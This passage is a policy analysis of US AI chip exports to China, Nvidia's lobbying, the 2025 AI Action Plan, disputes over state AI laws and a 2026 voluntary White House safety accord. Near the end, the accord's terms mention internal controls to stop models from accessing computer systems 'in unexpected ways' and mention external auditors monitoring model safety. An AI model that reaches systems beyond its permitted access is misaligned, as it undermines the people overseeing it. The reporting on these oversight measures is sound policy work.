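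He also argues that Chinese developers who start on Nvidia hardware are likely to stay, because they write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt and retest them to use another company's chips. Huawei then has fewer people improving the software for its own chips. Kress made the same point when she said that Nvidia wanted "to win the support of every developer", as quoted by Capital Brief.

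Huang doesn't oppose all controls, and told two House committees in December 2026 that national security requires some boundaries. But a year earlier, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*, he said that offering China weaker chips would drive buyers away without slowing Beijing. This helps explain why Nvidia wasn't satisfied with the H20 and asked to sell Blackwell chips.

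Anthropic has made the fullest case against selling AI chips to China. Its head of national security, Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that frontier AI requires energy, talent and computing power, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. Selling it chips would therefore relieve its main shortage. Chhabra asked the administration to keep refusing Blackwell sales and to refuse sales of H200-class chips as well. Trump approved H200 sales to China six days after the testimony.

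Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies produced around a hundred times as many of the American-designed chips. He cited testimony from the Commerce Department's leaders, Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler. Kessler later defended the H200 decision in a press release by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

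He also rejected the idea that American chips would keep China dependent. He said Beijing's "dual circulation" strategy aims to free China from foreign suppliers while making other countries rely on Chinese ones. By his account, China would buy American chips only until its own factories could meet its needs, as he thought had happened with 5G equipment. Anthropic has its own interest in the matter, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips.

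### Evidence on Huawei and Chinese demand

Whether Huang is right depends largely on what limits Huawei. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, he is right, because a ban would supply them. But if it lacks the machines to make more chips, it couldn't fill the extra orders. Chhabra testified that China was struggling to make advanced chips at scale without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces and which China cannot legally buy. The high defect rates that Anthropic reported for Huawei's chips fit this explanation. The limit may not be permanent, though, and Huang's claim is partly about the next decade.

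Beijing's conduct also counts against Huang, though less clearly. China discouraged purchases of the H20 and then the H200 when Washington was willing to allow both, so Huawei's protected market is at least partly Beijing's own doing. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the American bans not to rely on Nvidia. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, made a similar point to Global Times, saying that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". If that's the reason, alternating between allowing and banning sales may hurt Nvidia's influence more than consistently doing either.

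The same article describes what Chinese companies can do without Nvidia. In June 2026, China Mobile and Huawei tested a system on Huawei's Ascend chips for running models with long inputs, a task that suits the H200. Chen Jing, a technology researcher, said that Chinese chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running finished models, but that training the next flagship models would be harder because thousands or tens of thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. He expected the H20s and H200s already in China to sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. Chen's admission about training deserves more weight than his confidence about running models, because the article appeared in a state-run newspaper, which has a reason to play down dependence on American chips.

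Chen also thought that a long interruption would lead Chinese developers to adapt their software to domestic chips, which would weaken the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia. So Huang's mechanism and the shortage Chhabra described are probably both real. To compare their size, it would help to know how many chips Huawei made and sold in periods with and without competition from Nvidia, and how much of leading Chinese models' training ran on licensed chips.

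The sales figures give only a rough idea of how many chips were sold, because the number depends on the mix of models. At Anthropic's price of about $23,500 for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy around 100,000 chips, enough to matter to a lab short of computing power. But even four such quarters would total less than a fifth of the $50 billion market Huang described. On the evidence so far, the licensed sales probably helped Chinese AI developers more than they held back Huawei, which would have struggled to fill the orders itself.

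### How Nvidia lobbied

Nvidia said little publicly about politics before 2023 and traditionally spent little on direct lobbying, according to Fortune (2025). By 2025 it had built a large lobbying operation, but much of its influence still depended on Huang's access to Trump. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* (2025) reported that Huang met separately with the president and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025. Trump announced the H200 decision five days later. The timing suggests that Huang's visit may have influenced the decision, but Trump's discussion of Chinese chip purchases with President Xi Jinping that October may also have done so.

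Nvidia had a harder time persuading Congress. In 2025, lawmakers considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to certify that American customers had priority before exporting advanced chips to China. Major cloud providers backed the bill. They buy these chips in huge numbers, so they had a commercial reason to want priority. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that the company would "never deprive American customers", and the White House reportedly urged Congress to reject it, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*.

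If Nvidia never deprives American customers, the certification should have been a small burden. Its better argument would be that when chips are scarce, someone can claim that almost any export delayed an American order. Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence legislation, which 3DTested described as a possible "big lobbying win" for Nvidia. But about six weeks later, BIS put a similar condition into the H200 rule, which a president can change more easily than a law.

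Supporters of stricter controls tried again, preparing a Secure and Feasible Exports Act that would make the existing limits on chip sales to China permanent law. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would, as introduced, let congressional committees review and block licences for advanced chips bound for China. Lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, and Senator Elizabeth Warren was warning that corporate profit could override national security.

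Representative Bill Foster's Chip Security Act would require ways to track chips. The industry opposed it, but Nvidia privately told Foster that the tracking was technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia could still consider the requirement a bad idea, but the admission removes technical infeasibility as an easy objection.

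On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run an effort costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve chip sales to China. Part of it went through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose board he had long sat on. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026) gives further details of the allegations. Three unnamed sources said that Teter spoke with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, several times a day. A former official of the association said he had "co-opted" it to lobby against stricter controls. Nvidia's lobbying staff had grown from four in 2022 to 34.

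Public filings account for only about $6.8 million of CBS's total. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025 and that the association spent $1.8 million, the most in its history. Pritchard could not trace the other $3.7 million. Even the documented spending may not all have concerned China, because lobbying totals usually cover everything an organisation lobbies on. Both totals are small compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia's reported spending for all of 2025 was about 0.2% of the value of its shipments to China in one quarter of 2026.

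### Diverted chips and the Senate hearing

The argument about licensed sales became harder for Nvidia in November 2026, when attention moved to chips that had allegedly reached China illegally. Huang resigned as chief executive that month but returned within 11 days. Nvidia said on 23 November that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board's chair had said days earlier that the board did not intend to bring him back. The board said it had taken input from "senior levels" of the US government before deciding.

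Nvidia also changed how it oversees exports. A new board committee, made up only of independent directors, will supervise trade compliance and national security risks, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer. It says it is cooperating with government investigations. These steps do not establish that Nvidia broke the law, but Bessent has said publicly that he wants to know who at the company knew about possible compliance failures and how senior they were.

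CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported insiders' claims that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. If these allegations are true, they are a serious problem for the January rule, because its cap, customer checks and laboratory tests apply only to chips whose exporters ask for a licence. Senior Democrats on two congressional committees have opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

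Huang maintained his position in written remarks for the House committees on 1 December, saying that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked him about smuggling. The smuggling evidence could support either side of the argument over chip sales to China. Chinese buyers who take legal risks to get Nvidia's chips evidently prefer them to Huawei's, as Huang would expect, but they also seem to be short of computing power, as Anthropic says. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators would question him about Nvidia's sales to China.

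## How the companies received the July 2025 Action Plan and the policies that followed

The White House responded to most of the companies' March requests on 23 July 2025, when it released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's three parts cover speeding up innovation, building data centres and power supply, and exporting American AI while keeping advanced chips from rivals. Michigan Public (2025) reported that officials expected more than 90 policy actions to follow within a year. But IAPP noted that the plan was only advisory. Agencies still had to carry out each recommendation, and some of what the companies wanted required action by Congress.

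Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on data centre permits, exports of American AI, and "unbiased" AI in government, according to Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025). He also gave a speech that went further than the plan on copyright and state laws.

### Requests and results

| Subject | What companies asked for in March 2025 | What the plan recommended |
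|---|---|---|
| State laws | OpenAI and Google wanted preemption; Meta objected to differing state rules | Weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds; no preemption |
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted support for fair use | Nothing |
| Open-weight models | Meta wanted no export controls on them and more federal use | Leave release to the developer; encourage adoption by smaller businesses |
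| Government testing | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wanted federal experts to test for national security risks | Test in partnership with developers |
| Energy and permits | Faster permits and more power; OpenAI also wanted tax credits and loans | Faster permits, federal land and grid upgrades; no new subsidy for data centres |
| Federal purchasing | Easier sales to agencies | A shared purchasing system, with a condition about ideological bias |
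| Export controls | Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls; Google and Microsoft wanted fewer limits on friendly countries | Stricter enforcement, chip location checks and more exports to allies |

The Action Plan was good for the companies that wanted federal testing. Commerce had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the White House now gave it many tasks, including testing frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons, looking for back doors in Chinese models, and recruiting leading researchers. The White House reasoned that American developers were ahead, so adversaries would soon have models with the same dangers. The plan did not oblige any developer to take part.

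Anthropic got part of what it wanted on security. It had asked for standards for the clusters where companies train their models. The White House plan called for new technical standards for high-security data centres, but these were for military and intelligence work. The plan offered companies government help in protecting their own laboratories against hackers and insider threats.

The White House was stricter with biologists than with AI developers. It wanted every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Officials therefore accepted that voluntary promises can be too weak when the danger is a pathogen, but they didn't apply that reasoning to the AI models that might help someone design one.

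The Action Plan did not directly address Google's request that developers not be held responsible for their customers' misuse. In the closest passage, the White House told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to review investigations begun under Biden so that they would not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) named Microsoft as a likely beneficiary. Google had also asked for rules "based on existing regulations", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The plan comes close to this by suggesting that regulators use model evaluations when they apply existing law.

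Meta got most of what it wanted on open-weight models. The plan calls releasing a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and adopts Meta's argument that open models could become global standards and therefore have strategic value. It doesn't discuss the objection that China can use open models too. It also notes that governments often hold data too sensitive to send to a closed-model company, but its specific measure to spread open models is for small and medium-sized businesses, not federal agencies.

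Trump kept more of Biden's energy policy for AI than the plan's promise to reject "radical climate dogma" suggests. One of his three orders revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which had offered federal land for AI data centres with clean power requirements, but Trump kept the offer of land without those requirements. The plan set no target like the 50 gigawatts Anthropic had proposed, and it left out the financial help OpenAI had wanted. OpenAI asked again in a letter of 27 October 2025, in which Lehane urged the White House science office to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment.

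The plan does not mention copyright, but Trump discussed it at the launch. He said no AI programme could succeed if it had to pay for "every single article, book or anything else" it learned from, according to the transcript in the Institute for Policy Innovation's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*. eWeek's *Trump* also quotes him as saying "China's not doing it", an argument Lehane had made in March. But the plan did not direct government lawyers to support the companies in the lawsuits over training.

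Both sides of the export dispute could find support in the plan's passages on chips. Anthropic could cite the statement that denying adversaries computing power is a matter of national security, and the new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The cloud companies could cite the programme for selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. The plan did not mention the H20 chip, whose sale to China the administration had allowed again about a week earlier.

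### Who praised the plan and who criticised it

The day after the launch, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of favourable quotations. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the plan "a bold step to create the right regulatory environment" for companies like his to invest in America. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*, he argued that China's government was removing obstacles for its AI companies and building huge amounts of energy capacity, so the United States had to do the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia praised the president rather than any measure, saying America's "unique advantage" was Trump.

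The list contains nothing from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Lehane did praise the plan on LinkedIn, writing that it would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre names Microsoft, but not Google, among the companies that praised the plan.

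The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) applauded the administration for "fixing a regulatory landscape hobbled by conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach". This overstated the plan's effect, because the plan could not cancel any state laws.

Anthropic gave the most detailed and most mixed response to the plan of the large developers. It welcomed faster permits, federal adoption of AI and the support for CAISI, and noted that many of the recommendations matched its March submission. But it "would have liked to see the report do more" on transparency, and wanted leading developers to be required to publish how they test their models and manage catastrophic risks. It also objected to the renewed H20 sales, which it thought inconsistent with the plan's argument for export controls.

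The White House included Anthropic's statement in its list but replaced everything between the opening praise and the closing paragraphs with an ellipsis. This removed the request for transparency rules and the criticism of the H20 decision. A closing mention of "strong export controls" remained, but a reader of the list could easily take it as agreement with the administration.

Some of the industry's sharpest criticism was of the plan's condition that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association whose members include Google, liked much of the plan but told Axios (2025) that the related executive order was ambiguous and would not help companies comply. Caleb Withers of the think tank CNAS gave Axios the example of a model that advises on future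 weather trends, which has to draw on the politically contested field of climate science. Avoiding such subjects would make a model worse, and developers can't know in advance which answers an official will consider biased.

Outside the industry, Jim Secreto, former chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, said the plan "abandons safeguards" that had protected national security and public trust. More than 90 public interest groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose what they regarded as corporate lobbying at the expense of workers and families.

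### The dispute over state laws

The plan's cautious wording about the states followed a defeat in Congress. In the spring of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax bill. The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, eWeek reported.

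Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*. He agreed that inconsistent state laws could be a burden, but called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He mainly objected that it would stop the states from acting without setting any national policy instead. He wrote that AI might change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as quoted in Fortune.

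The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, gave a reason similar to Amodei's. She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on online privacy and children's safety. Lehane warned afterwards of "a maze of conflicting rules", while Nvidia and Google signalled they would now work for a federal framework, according to *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority*.

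Three weeks later, the White House tried a weaker method of limiting state AI laws in the Action Plan. Agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded AI-related discretionary funds, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state rules interfered with its work. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Trump was blunter in his launch speech, saying he wanted "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future".

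Anthropic also preferred a single national standard, but it would not support blocking state AI laws while the federal government failed to act. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier models that became law later that month. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. These requirements are similar to the federal transparency rule that Anthropic had found missing from the Action Plan.

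The endorsement soon became part of a public quarrel. In October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was pushing for rules that would benefit it, for instance because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic sells to thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan.

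Amodei has the stronger argument about start-ups, because the exemption covers nearly all of them. The charge still has some merit when applied to large competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks, so a law requiring such frameworks would cost them less than it would cost a large competitor without one. But the advantage would be small, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can also afford to document how it tests the model.

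That winter the administration returned to the issue of state AI laws. Huang criticised state-by-state regulation after he met Trump in early December, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the subject (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025). In it, he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed Commerce to identify burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to propose a federal law. To override state laws, the administration still had to win in court or persuade Congress. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Colorado had become the test case in court by October 2026.

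In Congress, the proposal to ban state AI laws came to include requirements for companies in return. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law. In exchange for relief from state rules on AI development, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

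This resembles the exchange OpenAI proposed in March 2025, except that the draft made the audits compulsory, whereas OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation. Even so, House Democrats rejected it within hours, unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze on state laws, and a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In early December 2026, federal law still did not preempt state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January after winning the November midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard along with tougher oversight. If it does, the companies may get the single set of rules they have wanted since March 2025, though probably with more obligations than most asked for.

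### Voluntary oversight in 2026

By then the administration had also partly returned to overseeing frontier models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?*. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

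The first deadlines came on 3 December, when the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the terms:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce internal controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".
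- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting Semafor. The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, since companies have 28 days to hire an auditor, but the standards the auditor would presumably check them against are due a month later. The White House's announcement did not specify what the auditors may see or whether they can publish their findings, and much will depend on both.

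Biden's 2023 order was stronger than the accord in one respect, because it made reporting to the government compulsory. But it did not require an outside auditor, a board review or continuous monitoring of how a model behaves inside the company. Companies promise more checks on themselves under the accord, though its announced terms give the government no comparable right to see the results.

The accord more closely resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained before his order, though its duties and dates are more specific. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, and Nvidia joined them that September. Five of the six companies at the December 2026 meeting had therefore already made safety promises to Biden's White House.

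Anthropic joined the accord while it was fighting the government in court. The two agreed on data centres and testing but disagreed on military use. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, four days before the signing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.
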